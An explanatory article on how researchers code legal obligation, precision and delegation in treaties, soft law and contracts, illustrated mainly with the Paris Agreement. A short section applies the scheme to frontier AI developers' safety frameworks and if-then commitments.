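# Coding precision and obligation in treaties, soft law and contracts, and its use on frontier AI safety commitments

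## The three dimensions, and how rules differ from standards

Legalization is the degree to which an arrangement between states, companies or other actors resembles law. The term comes from the study of international politics, where agreements range from trade treaties with their own appeal tribunal to summit declarations with no legal force. To compare agreements, scholars code them by giving each text, or each commitment in it, a value on a fixed scale. With enough coded agreements, they can ask whether states keep exact promises more often than vague ones, or whether trade treaties are more binding than environmental ones. Economists and lawyers code private contracts in much the same way. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish documents on how they will manage severe risks from their models. Researchers can also ask how far these documents commit the company,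 how exactly they describe what it must do, and whether anyone outside the company can judge whether it has done so.

The scheme dates from 2000, when political scientists and international lawyers filled an issue of the journal *International Organization* with studies of law in world politics. In that issue, *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) defined legalization along three dimensions: obligation, precision and delegation.

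### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation is the extent to which a rule or commitment legally binds the actors who accept it. For Abbott and colleagues, a legal bond differs in kind from a moral one or from the pressure of a stronger neighbour because it brings the rules and procedures of the legal system into play. A state must perform a binding treaty in good faith even where its domestic law conflicts with it. A state that breaks the treaty is responsible whether or not anyone can show intent, and an injured state may claim reparation or, within limits, retaliate. A government accused of a breach can dispute the treaty's text, purpose or exceptions, but it cannot simply plead that compliance has become inconvenient. The forest principles of 1992, whose full title describes them as a "non-legally binding" statement, have none of these legal effects, so a state can only complain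 and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether the difference matters much in practice when no court backs the treaty. They point out that states choose between binding and non-binding forms with great care, which suggests that governments believe it matters.

Precision is the extent to which rules unambiguously define the conduct they require, allow or forbid. A precise rule makes clear both the objective and the means of reaching it, which leaves little room for reasonable people to read it differently. A set of rules is precise only if each rule is clear and the rules do not contradict one another. Precise sets of rules are often long and dense, but they need not be.

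Delegation is the extent to which the parties have given third parties authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes, and possibly to make further rules. The third party may be a court, an arbitrator or an administrative organisation.

All three dimensions are matters of degree, and later sections cover the graded indicators that Abbott and colleagues proposed for each. In principle, drafters can combine any level of one with any level of the others. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. TRIPs, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, is high on all three.

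### The eight combinations

If each dimension is rated either high or low, there are eight possible types. Abbott and colleagues list them in a table, shown here with one of their examples per row.

| Type | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | TRIPs |
| II | High | Low | High | The original competition rules of the European Economic Community |
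| III | High | High | Low | The 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer |
| IV | Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21, the action programme of the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development |
| V | High | Low | Low | The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer |
| VI | Low | Low | High (moderate) | The High Commissioner on National Minorities of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) |
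| VII | Low | High | Low | The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | The balance of power between states |

Two ideal types fall outside the rows: perfectly hard law above the first, and anarchy, with no legal norms or institutions, below the last.

The rows run roughly from most to least legalized, with obligation given the most weight, then delegation, then precision. Abbott and colleagues call obligation a peculiarly important facet of legalization without arguing the point at length, but their account suggests a reason. Without a legal bond there can be no breach in the legal sense, and so nothing for a court to remedy. They are more explicit about delegation, which outranks precision because interpretation by third parties is central to legal institutions and can make a vague text precise over time. The European competition rules,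 for example, began as loose prohibitions that court judgments and regulations developed into a detailed body of law. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute that bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", developed similarly. For this reason Abbott and colleagues treat many type II arrangements as virtually equal to type I. The Montreal Protocol was more precise than the competition rules from the start, but it stands one row lower because it created no authority that could develop it in the same way.

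Abbott and colleagues give no numbers for this order, but weights of 4 for obligation, 3 for delegation and 2 for precision reproduce it exactly, with row scores of 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0. Any weights give the same order if obligation counts for more than delegation, delegation for more than precision, and obligation for less than the other two combined. If obligation outweighed the other two combined, the Vienna Convention, which is binding but vague, would move above Agenda 21, which is elaborate but not binding.

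Abbott and colleagues say that ranking type IV above type V in general is not instructive, and that the answer depends on the particular forms of obligation, precision and delegation in each case. They also have doubts about the order of the lower rows. High delegation in the full sense, to a court or something like one, almost never occurs without legal obligation. Agenda 21 and the OSCE High Commissioner have administrative or operational authority instead, so the table qualifies their delegation as moderate. One could therefore reasonably place the Helsinki Final Act, a fairly precise text that its signatories chose not to make binding, above the High Commissioner's mandate. For these reasons, the table should be read "indicatively, not as a strict ordering". Turning the row numbers into a score from one to eight adds an assumption that Abbott and colleagues rejected.

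The two-value scale causes some of the trouble. Abbott and colleagues describe the Helsinki Final Act as moderately precise in their text, but their table has only two values, so the Act has to count as high.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, a companion article in the same issue by two of the five authors, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, uses a finer shorthand. It gives each dimension a letter, O, P or D. According to Dominic Ricottone's wiki summary, a capital letter stands for a high value, a small letter for a moderate one and a dash for a low one. A binding arrangement with a strong court but only moderately exact rules is {O,p,D}. TRIPs is {O,P,D}, the Vienna Convention is {O,-,-}, and the Helsinki Final Act, on the description in the text, would be {-,p,-}. Agenda 21 would be {-,P,d}.

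A dash means a low level, not a complete absence. Abbott and Snidal illustrate the three levels for delegation. A consultative body that helps member states bargain counts as low. An institution that gathers information on a large scale, monitors the parties or offers non-binding arbitration is coded with a small d. The capital D is for strong powers of adjudication or independent administrative power. The small d is useful for any text that sets up some outside check but not a court, which is common in international affairs.

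### Rules and standards

Precision is closely related to the distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, and "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard. Both regulate the same conduct and can be fully binding, but they differ in who decides what counts as a violation, and when. With the speed limit, a community decides in advance, usually through its legislature, that driving above a certain speed is unacceptable. With the ban on reckless driving, a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver's conduct was reckless. The court can consider circumstances such as fog or an empty street, but drivers know less exactly what is prohibited.

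Most legal systems mix rules and standards. European competition law prohibits agreements that fix prices, a type of harmful conduct its drafters could name in advance. They could not foresee every other harmful agreement, so they also prohibited agreements whose object or effect is to distort competition, and left the European Court to work out which ones those are.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between the two as a matter of cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to investigate the problem and settle the content in advance. A standard is cheap to enact but tends to cost more in use, because people must guess how it applies before they act and adjudicators must apply it afterward. If a rule costs A more to write than a standard and saves B each time somebody interprets or applies it, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of uses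 exceeds A divided by B. For example, a rule that costs an extra 10,000 dollars to draft and saves 20 dollars per use breaks even after 500 uses. Speed limits govern an enormous number of very similar trips, so it makes sense to work out the number once. When conduct is rare or different every time, a legislature that writes a detailed rule may do a lot of work for cases that never arise.

Kaplow adds that people act on the law as they understand it. If they can easily find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to match its content than to match the content of a standard that a court has yet to decide. But rules fit individual cases badly. A speed limit of 50 forbids a careful driver from going faster on a clear road but allows a reckless one to do 45 in fog.

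He also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. One speed limit for all roads is a simple rule, while a schedule of limits by vehicle, road and weather is a complex one. A court that applies a standard may likewise ask one crude question or weigh twenty factors. Abbott and colleagues place standards towards the low end of precision and observe that precise sets of rules are often highly elaborated. A coder who follows them can therefore give a provision a high precision score just because it is detailed, even if the detail is a long list of considerations that somebody will weigh later.

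A standard also needs somebody to apply it. "Due care" works in domestic law because courts hear cases and build up precedents. Most of international politics has no such system. Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors a vague international norm is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves, and that no legislature can overturn a reading that suits them. They conclude that precision is an especially significant mark of legalization at the international level. This fits a little awkwardly with the low weight they give precision in their table. The two positions are compatible if precision matters least where there is a strong court and much more where there is none, but one fixed set of weights cannot express that.

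### Soft law and incomplete contracts

The wide range of arrangements between full law and no law is usually called soft law. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) uses Abbott and Snidal's definition, under which an arrangement is soft law if it is weak on one or more of the three dimensions. A formally binding treaty with terms so vague that each party may do almost anything is therefore soft law, and so is a precise text that binds nobody.

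Many lawyers use a simpler test and classify a norm as either legally binding or not. Some go further and hold that the term "soft law" makes no sense, since law is binding by definition. Shaffer and Pollack think this binary view is right for judges, who must treat an instrument as binding or not to decide a case. They think a graded view is right for negotiators, who have many intermediate options when drafting one. Negotiators use these options because softer terms are easier to agree on, limit governments' independence less and leave room to learn. Coding takes the negotiator's view, which suits the study of what drafters chose to write, but the resulting number does not show how a court would rule.

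Economists reach a similar view by studying private contracts. An incomplete contract does not specify what each party must do in every contingency. Practically all contracts are incomplete to some degree, because the parties cannot foresee everything and because writing down even what they can foresee takes time and money. Delegation is one remedy, since the parties need not settle everything at the start if a court or agency can interpret and extend the terms later. On this view, a standard backed by a court is a deliberate gap with a procedure for filling it. A later section describes how researchers measure such gaps in commercial contracts.

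### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier AI developer, a company at the leading edge of AI capabilities, describes how it will assess and manage severe risks as its models become more capable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Most such efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements. In treaty coding terms, most frameworks are therefore soft law at least on the obligation dimension. Their coding on the other two dimensions depends on the wording of each commitment.

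Many important commitments take an if-then form, in which the developer promises to take a stated measure once a model reaches a stated capability. This is meant to settle the response before the dangerous capability exists and before the company has a finished product it wants to sell. In 2025, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released the models with additional safeguards. The trigger was the failure to rule out a capability rather than proof that the models had it. A framework that sets the trigger at "has been shown to" and one that sets it at "cannot be ruled out" may look alike, but they would call for safeguards at quite different times.

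Each half of an if-then commitment can resemble a rule or a standard. A condition that names a test and a passing score is a rule. A condition such as "substantially increases the risk" or a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is a standard. If no outsider has authority to apply the standard, the company that made the promise decides whether the condition has been met and whether the response is good enough. Abbott and colleagues described this thin institutional setting for states.

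### What the scheme leaves out

The measure deliberately leaves out two things that readers often expect it to capture. The first is stringency, meaning how much a rule demands. A non-binding declaration can have the same wording as a binding treaty, and a binding treaty can ask its members to do only what they already do. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, notes that some agreements demand deep policy changes while others merely ratify the status quo, and treats this as separate from whether the agreement is binding. The *Introduction* by Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues (2000) gives a case in which only the legal status changed. Voluntary United Nations guidelines on hazardous pesticides and chemicals became binding treaties, which it classes as a change in obligation.

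Precision also differs from stringency. Abbott and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Fred Schauer. If drivers normally go 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" as 10 miles per hour below their normal speed, a "drive slowly" sign brings them down to 40, while a far more precise speed limit of 55 changes nothing. Exact wording can also create exceptions and loopholes. Abbott and colleagues still expect that, for most rules that require or forbid conduct, vague wording weakens the rule by inviting self-serving interpretation, at least where nobody has clear authority to interpret it. This expectation is about rules on average, so a high precision score does not show that a particular rule is demanding. For example, an AI developer's promise to run one named test once a year and do nothing about the result would score high on precision if it were worded exactly.

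The second exclusion is compliance. Legalization describes the rules and the procedures around them, not whether anyone obeys them. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out so that researchers could test whether more legalized agreements produce more of it. If it were part of the definition, the answer would be true by construction. Some scholars object that the definition therefore misses what makes law matter, and Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope argued in 2001 that a formal definition obscures how legal norms work. Shaffer and Pollack concede much of this, since states can ignore binding judgments and softer instruments sometimes change behaviour more than hard ones. They keep the scheme because it captures something about how states make and implement international law. For anyone who codes texts, the objection is more a reason to collect separate evidence on behaviour than a reason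 to abandon the codes.

Abbott and colleagues think none of the three dimensions can be fully operationalized, that is, converted into a procedure that reliably yields a value for any text. They offer lists of indicators instead, and say that different formulations can be ranked by precision only "in a gross sense". Abbott and Snidal did not write formal coding criteria for their shorthand, because they meant their examples only as illustrations. A researcher coding two hundred treaties, or a dozen safety frameworks, must therefore decide which texts get a small p and which get a capital P. Two teams can draw that line in different places and both claim to follow the original definitions.

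## Coding obligation: how far a text binds its author

A code for obligation records how strongly a text commits the parties that adopt it. Coders first choose the unit of text to score, then establish whether the document as a whole has legal force, and then read the wording of each provision, including its conditions and exits. The order matters because the word "shall" creates a legal duty in a treaty but not in a political declaration. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a good test case for each step, since its negotiators argued over single words and lawyers have since classified it almost line by line.

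### Choosing the unit

The coding unit may be a whole instrument (a treaty or a declaration, for example), an article, or a single provision. Koremenos (2012), in *What’s Left Out and Why*, uses whole agreements. Her Continent of International Law project took a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's collection of registered treaties. The project recorded hundreds of details about each agreement, including any escape clauses, withdrawal clauses and reservations. (A reservation is a state's declaration that it does not accept a particular duty.)

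Coding whole agreements works for studying why states design treaties differently, but it does not show which duties inside a treaty are strong. The sample also covers only part of the range of obligation, because it comes from the UN register and so will contain few, if any, texts that states did not intend as treaties. For example, the states that signed the Helsinki Final Act signalled that it was not a treaty by ruling out its registration with the UN.

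Bodansky's *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016) separates the legal form of an agreement from the legal character of its provisions. A binding treaty can contain recommendations, factual observations and statements of opinion that oblige nobody to do anything. Rajamani's *The 2015 Paris Agreement* sorts the Agreement's core provisions into hard obligations, soft obligations and non-obligations. Rajamani served on the UN's drafting and advisory team in Paris, so she knew at first hand why negotiators had chosen particular words.

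Her table covers 13 paragraphs of Article 4, the article on cutting emissions. The result depends on the unit counted and the test applied.

| Unit and test | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole instrument: is it a treaty? | Yes, so obligation is high |
| Paragraphs of Article 4: does the wording create an obligation? | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| The same paragraphs: does each party have a mandatory duty with no qualifying words? | 3 of 13 (23%) |
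| Article 4(4) alone | Low, because it only recommends |

Her table is illustrative and omits some paragraphs, so the percentages are rough. A study that reports one of the four results without naming the unit is hard to interpret, though none of the results is wrong.

Even a paragraph can be too large a unit to code. Article 4(4) of the Paris Agreement contains three statements: developed countries should keep taking the lead, developing countries should keep enhancing their efforts, and developing countries "are encouraged" to move towards economy-wide targets. Coding these separately gives three codes, the last weaker than the others. But splitting also gives more weight to whatever the drafters spelled out at length. The Agreement contains many duties to report and none to reach a target, so each further reporting duty would raise its average score. One remedy is to score the main commitments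 separately from the procedural ones.

The coder must also decide where the document ends. Each party's national plan, its "nationally determined contribution", is kept in a public registry outside the Paris Agreement. Oberthür and Bodle (2016), in *Legal Form and Nature of the Paris Outcome*, treat this "housing" of national plans as a separate issue from the treaty's wording. A coder who includes the plans adds a large body of text whose force depends on the treaty articles that refer to it.

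### Legal status before wording

An international agreement has legal force if its parties intended to create legal obligations. Sometimes they state this intention. Abbott and colleagues explain that when they do not, it is inferred from the context, the negotiating history, the nature of the commitments and the form of the document. Signature, ratification, a clause on entry into force and registration with the UN count as evidence. In practice, governments assume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. This presumption does not cover a policy that a company publishes on its own.

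There is strong evidence that the Paris Agreement is binding. It has articles on how states consent to be bound, on entry into force (after 55 states with 55% of global emissions accept it) and on withdrawal. Its title is not evidence either way, because an instrument's name does not affect its status. According to Rajamani, the negotiators chose "Agreement" over "Protocol" in deference to the United States.

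Coders who skip this stage can mistake mandatory wording for legal obligation. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord, an earlier climate deal, was a political agreement without legal force, and Bodansky notes that "shall" creates no legal obligation in such a text. A search for mandatory verbs would still count the word as binding. The same problem arises with many UN General Assembly declarations and with the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Abbott and colleagues point out that these texts state seemingly unconditional duties although the bodies that adopted them had no direct power to make law.

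Coders can also make the opposite error of scoring a document as non-binding when another text gives it legal force. Decisions that the climate treaties' members make at their annual conferences are usually not binding. But the International Court of Justice (2025) observed, in its advisory opinion on climate change, that they can create binding obligations where a treaty provides for it. Its example is Article 4(8) of the Paris Agreement, which requires parties to supply information about their national plans in accordance with such decisions. Coders therefore have to check for cross-references from other texts before scoring a document as non-binding.

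Legal status is also easy to confuse with enforcement. Bodansky lists seven issues that commentators run together, and only two concern obligation as a coder would measure it: whether the instrument is a treaty and whether a given provision creates a legal duty. The others are precision, whether courts can apply the agreement, whether anyone can enforce it, whether it provides for transparency and review, and how it fits into domestic law. His main example is Anne-Marie Slaughter, who co-wrote *The Concept of Legalization*. Soon after the Paris conference, she called the agreement "essentially a statement of good intentions", partly because it lacks enforceable rules with sanctions. Bodansky replies that many, if not most, international agreements have little enforcement and are still law. A coder who lowers the obligation score because there is no court or sanction will usually lower the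 delegation score for the same reason, counting one weakness twice.

### The six-step ladder

Abbott and colleagues list indicators of obligation in descending order. The numbers in this table are added for convenience.

| Step | Indicator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unconditional obligation, with wording and form that show an intent to be legally bound | Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, under which a mission's archives and documents "shall be inviolable" at any time and in any place |
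| 2 | Political treaty with implicit conditions | An alliance that both sides expect to lapse if their interests diverge (a general illustration, as the original names no treaty) |
| 3 | Reservations, contingent obligations and escape clauses | The duties in the 1992 climate convention that depend on national priorities; the withdrawal clause of the 1963 test-ban treaty |
| 4 | Hortatory obligation, which urges an effort | Article IV of the International Monetary Fund's charter, under which members "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies |
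| 5 | Norms from bodies without law-making authority; recommendations and guidelines | The Rio Declaration; the OECD Guidelines on Multinational Enterprises |
| 6 | Explicit denial of any intent to be legally bound | The Helsinki Final Act; the 1992 forest principles |

Steps 5 and 6 of the ladder depend on the status of the whole document, while steps 3 and 4 depend on the wording of particular provisions in a document that is already binding. The coder therefore determines status first. If a text is a set of guidelines, all its provisions fall at step 5 or lower, however firm their verbs. Step 2 involves implicit conditions, which cannot be found by reading the text alone. A team that codes only documents should probably drop this step, or use it only where historical evidence shows what the parties expected.

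The two-value table in the same article measures obligation more coarsely than the ladder. It rates the 1985 ozone convention as high on obligation, although most of its substantive commitments use general or even hortatory language, which would put them near step 4. It also rates arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as high, although most arms control agreements contain an exit clause that belongs at step 3. "High" in the table seems to mean little more than "binding in form". A study that applies the ladder to each provision will therefore find less obligation in the same treaties than a study that uses the table, and the difference will come entirely from the coding.

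A code also applies as of a particular date, because a text's legal status can change. A non-binding declaration can shape what states do and expect of one another, and over time it may contribute to customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Supporters of such declarations sometimes claim that they have legal effect immediately, which opponents dispute. A coder can record the status at adoption and note any later change separately.

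### Conditions, escape clauses and withdrawal

A provision with a mandatory verb may still require very little because of a condition elsewhere in the sentence. Under Article 4(1) of the climate convention, all parties "shall" publish inventories of their emissions and adopt programmes to limit them, but a clause before the verb has them take into account their "specific national and regional development priorities, objectives and circumstances". Abbott and colleagues treat this as a contingent obligation, which softens the duty without removing it.

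Some conditions weaken an obligation more than others. A duty to report within a year of joining a treaty is firm once a party has joined. The phrase "as appropriate" weakens a duty much more, because the party itself usually decides what is appropriate. Article 7(9) of the Paris Agreement provides that each party "shall, as appropriate," engage in planning to adapt to climate change. A coder who records only the actor and the verb will give it the same score as Article 4(9), which requires each party to communicate a new national plan every five years. The coder can distinguish the two by asking whether a party could do nothing and still claim, on its own judgment, to have complied. The answer is plausibly yes for Article 7(9) and no for Article 4(9).

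Escape and withdrawal clauses raise the same question of who judges whether they apply. An escape clause suspends particular duties in some circumstances, and a withdrawal clause lets a party leave the agreement. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict certain civil rights when this is "necessary in a democratic society", and more broadly during a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Abbott and colleagues note that the drafters worded these exceptions quite precisely and that European institutions supervise their use, so a government cannot decide alone that its restrictions are necessary.

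The test-ban treaty lets a party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Most arms control agreements repeat this clause. It is self-judging, meaning nobody else has to agree with the party's decision, so it weakens the obligation more than the exceptions in the human rights convention do. Yet its drafters added it to limit a right of withdrawal that states might otherwise have thought unconditional. Other treaties, such as the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, let a party leave after a notice period without giving any reason. Whether a self-judging clause counts as strong or weak therefore depends on what the coder compares it with.

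Coders easily miss these exits because they usually appear near the end of a treaty, far from the duties they affect. A team that scores provisions one at a time may rate the ban on atmospheric tests as unconditional and the withdrawal clause as a separate permission, without connecting the two. It is safer to code exits once for the whole instrument and attach the result to every duty they cover. For each exit, the coder can record what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, which duties it affects and how much notice it requires.

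A duty without an exit clause is still not absolute, because international law recognises general defences, including necessity and a material change in the conditions on which an agreement rested. These defences apply to treaties generally, so they reduce the maximum obligation a treaty can impose but do not help distinguish one treaty from another.

### Modal verbs

Within a binding instrument, the main verb usually determines how strong a provision is. Bodansky and Rajamani agree on most of the code.

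| Wording | Usual meaning in a treaty | Example from the Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Legal duty | Article 4(9): each party shall communicate a plan every five years |
| will | Promise or expectation | Article 4(3): each new plan will go beyond the last |
| should, strive, encourage | Recommendation | Article 4(19): parties should strive to draw up long-term strategies |
| recognize, acknowledge | Shared opinion, with no duty | Article 7(2): parties recognize that adaptation is a global challenge |

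"May" grants a permission or a right, so it belongs on a separate scale from duties. Neither author classifies "must", which is more common in domestic regulations than in treaties and normally means the same as "shall". "Will" needs the most care. The negotiators of Article 4(3) considered "shall" and rejected it, which is strong evidence that "will" does not create a duty there. In other kinds of document, where "shall" was never an option, "will" may be the firmest verb the author uses. Researchers who code labour contracts need their own verb list for similar reasons.

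Rajamani and Bodansky, both specialists in climate law writing in the same year, disagree about whether "are to" creates an obligation. Article 3 of the Paris Agreement provides that all parties "are to undertake and communicate ambitious efforts". Rajamani lists this among the provisions that create obligations, while Bodansky lists "are to" among the verbs that merely state goals or expectations. Because specialists can disagree about such phrases, a coding manual should list them and specify in advance how to code each one.

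The grammatical subject also matters. "Each Party shall" creates an individual duty, so a state that fails to act is in breach. "Parties shall cooperate" may create only a collective duty, which makes it harder to say who has failed. Article 4(5) of the Paris Agreement provides that "support shall be provided" to developing countries without naming a provider. Bodansky reads this as an obligation on the institutions of the climate regime in general, not on any one state. A plural subject can still create individual duties. Under Article 4(13), "Parties shall account" for their national plans, and Bodansky concludes from the context that each party has to do so individually.

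### The Institutional Grammar

Many researchers record these features using a scheme from political economy. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Crawford and Ostrom proposed a common syntax for the statements that govern behaviour in groups. Its five components are the actor, the modal (whether the actor must, may or must not do something), the aim (the action or outcome), the conditions, and the sanction for failing to comply. Coders often call it ADICO, after the original labels: attributes, deontic, aim, conditions and "or else". Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues were the first to code legislation with it, using two American laws. Later versions add a component for the object of the action.

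Teaching material from the University of Zaragoza, based on a codebook by Christopher Frantz and Saba Siddiki, gives an example from organic farming in which certified farmers must send an agency a plan every year, or the agency may suspend their certification. The table compares this statement with four provisions of the Paris Agreement.

| Statement | Actor | Modal | Aim | Conditions | Sanction |
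|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic farming | Organic farmers | must | send the agency a yearly plan | once certified | suspension of certification |
| Paris 4(2), first sentence | Each party | shall | prepare, communicate and maintain national plans | none | none |
| Paris 7(9) | Each party | shall | engage in adaptation planning | as appropriate | none |
| Paris 4(5) | missing | shall | provide support to developing countries | none | none |
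| Paris 7(2) | Parties | missing | recognize that adaptation is a global challenge | none | none |

The main benefit of filling in each field is that it exposes gaps. A coder filling in the actor for Article 4(5) will notice that there is none, and one filling in the conditions for Article 7(9) will notice "as appropriate". The sanction is often in a different sentence from the duty, so the coder may have to join the two before filling in a row. Under the codebook, a statement with no stated condition applies in all circumstances by default.

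Crawford and Ostrom use the five components to sort statements into three types. A statement with all five is a rule, one that lacks only a sanction is a norm, and one with neither a sanction nor a modal is a shared strategy, which describes what people generally do. Their use of "rule" is unrelated to the distinction between rules and standards. "Do not drive recklessly, or you will lose your licence" is a rule in their sense, although that distinction would class it as a standard. Article 7(2) has the form of a shared strategy but describes an opinion, not a practice. Coders should set aside statements of opinion like this before assigning types.

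The grammar and the six-step ladder also differ on what makes a statement strong. The grammar's fullest type of statement requires a sanction. Article 24 of the diplomatic relations convention, the model for the top of the ladder, has no sanction and does not name the actors who must leave the archives alone. In Koremenos's sample, 77 of the 234 agreements (33%) contain a formal punishment provision. The share is 46% for economic agreements and 9% for environmental ones. Most treaty duties would therefore count as norms in Crawford and Ostrom's terms, whatever their legal force.

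A missing sanction in the text is also weak evidence that no sanction exists. Koremenos argues that states sometimes leave punishment out deliberately because they already understand that it is possible. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no formal punishment provisions even though its members have strong reasons to cheat. The grammar's sanction column is best treated as a description of the text, with a separate variable for what happens to violators. The grammar also does not record legal status. "Farmers must send a plan" gets the same row whether it comes from a statute or a leaflet, so the coder still needs the earlier stage to tell them apart.

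### Sorting the Paris Agreement

Rajamani judges each provision on six elements: its location in the agreement, whom it addresses, whether it sets a norm, its verb, its precision and the oversight that applies to it. These elements cover more than obligation, since precision and oversight are separate dimensions of legalization. Her categories of hard, soft and non-obligation therefore suit a lawyer who wants an overall judgment better than a researcher who wants to test whether precision and obligation have different effects.

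Her column of provisions that create obligations lists 24 articles and paragraphs. By her account, only five of them, all on emissions or transparency, place an unqualified mandatory duty on each party. The rest fall short of that test, for instance because they contain phrases such as "as appropriate", address the parties collectively or name no actor. Article 10(2) requires parties to strengthen cooperation on technology but gives no concrete guidance on how, so she concludes that it is in effect a soft obligation.

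Article 4(2), which is central to the treaty, shows why the aim needs as much attention as the verb. Each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" national plans "that it intends to achieve", and the parties shall pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving them. The mandatory "shall" applies to preparing, communicating and maintaining the plans and to pursuing the measures, but not to achieving the plans. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct rather than of result. The European Union and small island states wanted parties to be legally required to implement or achieve their plans, but the United States, China and India, among others, refused. A legal note from the United Nations states that parties have no obligation to achieve their national plans. A coder who recorded only "shall" and "national plans" would report binding emissions targets, although the negotiators agreed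 that the targets would not be binding.

The dispute over Article 4(4) came in the last hours of the conference. The French hosts had presented a final text for delegates to accept or reject as a whole. In it, developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead with economy-wide targets for reducing emissions, while developing countries "should" continue their efforts. The United States could not accept a mandatory target. After hurried talks in the room and between senior officials outside it, the UN climate secretariat changed "shall" to "should" and treated the original as a typographical error. Bodansky describes the change as correcting a mistake that had turned an intended recommendation into a binding duty. Rajamani describes the negotiations behind the correction and is less definite about whether the original wording was only a mistake.

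The effect of the change on the score depends on the unit being coded. The whole instrument was a treaty before and after the change, so its score does not move. Of the 13 Article 4 paragraphs in Rajamani's table, the number that create obligations falls from 9 to 8, or from 69% to 62%. The statement about developed countries drops from an obligation to a recommendation. Its content hardly changed, because developed countries had already adopted such targets under earlier, non-binding decisions. The episode is close to a clean case of obligation varying while the demand stays the same, and it nearly prevented the conference from reaching agreement. Governments evidently cared about a detail that only the smallest unit can capture.

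Rajamani's non-obligations include several paragraphs on adaptation. In Article 7(4), parties recognize that greater cuts in emissions can reduce the need to adapt. This requires nothing of anyone, and such statements normally belong in a treaty's preamble. But the paragraph was difficult to secure, because African governments had asked for a quantified adaptation goal and developed countries feared they would have to pay for it. The paragraph correctly scores zero for obligation, even though it mattered to the parties.

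Courts can also read a provision more strongly than its verb suggests. They interpret a treaty by considering the ordinary meaning of its words together with their context and the treaty's purpose, which the International Court of Justice calls a "single combined operation". According to IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* (2025), the Court concluded that the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C is legally binding under the Paris Agreement. The article setting out the temperature goal uses the phrase "aims to strengthen the global response", which a coder working from verbs would score low. The American Society of International Law reports that the Court also requires parties to "act with due diligence" when they take climate measures. The opinion is advisory and does not itself bind states, but governments and judges will cite it.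 Coders can record such rulings with a date in a separate variable, so that the code for the text does not change each time a court interprets it.

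## Coding precision by human judgement

The phrase "as appropriate" makes the Paris Agreement's duty to plan for adaptation less precise as well as less binding, because nobody can say in advance how much planning is appropriate. Precision is harder to score than obligation, because coders have no short list of verbs like "shall" and "should" to look for. Some researchers use software to count vague words, while others ask trained readers to judge each text. Readers can consider context, but their results depend heavily on the scale and instructions they receive.

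### The precision ladder

Abbott and colleagues rank precision on a five-step scale. They quote several vague treaty provisions without assigning them to steps, so the numbers and examples in this table are only illustrative.

| Step | Indicator | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Determinate rules, with only narrow issues of interpretation | Paris Agreement: a new national plan every five years |
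| 2 | Substantial but limited issues of interpretation | Antarctic Treaty: no "measures of a military nature", such as bases or weapons tests |
| 3 | Broad areas of discretion | Labour side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement: "provide for high labor standards" |
| 4 | Standards, which have meaning only in specific situations | Commercial treaties: avoid "unreasonable" regulations |
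| 5 | Impossible to determine whether conduct complies | Commercial treaties: create "favorable conditions" for investment |

Two coders could easily disagree about the last three rows. Abbott and colleagues say that all three provisions leave broad discretion, which would put them all at step 3. But the indicators measure different things. "Discretion" is about who decides, "standards" is about when somebody settles the content, and "impossible to determine" is about whether anyone can check. A ban on "unreasonable" regulations can be a standard and also leave a government wide discretion, if no court hears complaints. A coding team therefore needs a tie-break rule, such as always choosing the lowest step that applies.

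The bottom of the precision scale also overlaps with obligation. Abbott and colleagues cite a US State Department manual for the point that very general undertakings with no criteria for performance often reflect an intent not to be legally bound. A coder who lowers the obligation score for this reason and also gives the provision a low precision score counts the same wording twice.

The ladder also does not rank rules by how much they change behaviour. The speed limit of 55 belongs on the top step even though it changed nothing, while the "drive slowly" sign that slowed drivers down belongs near the bottom. Abbott and colleagues explain in a footnote that a rule's effect depends partly on how the people subject to it understand it. A coder cannot determine that from the text.

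In 1985 John King Gamble tried to rank treaty wordings on a four-point scale of "concreteness", but Abbott and colleagues point out that he did not describe what the points meant. Later coders had to write their own rules.

### One score per agreement

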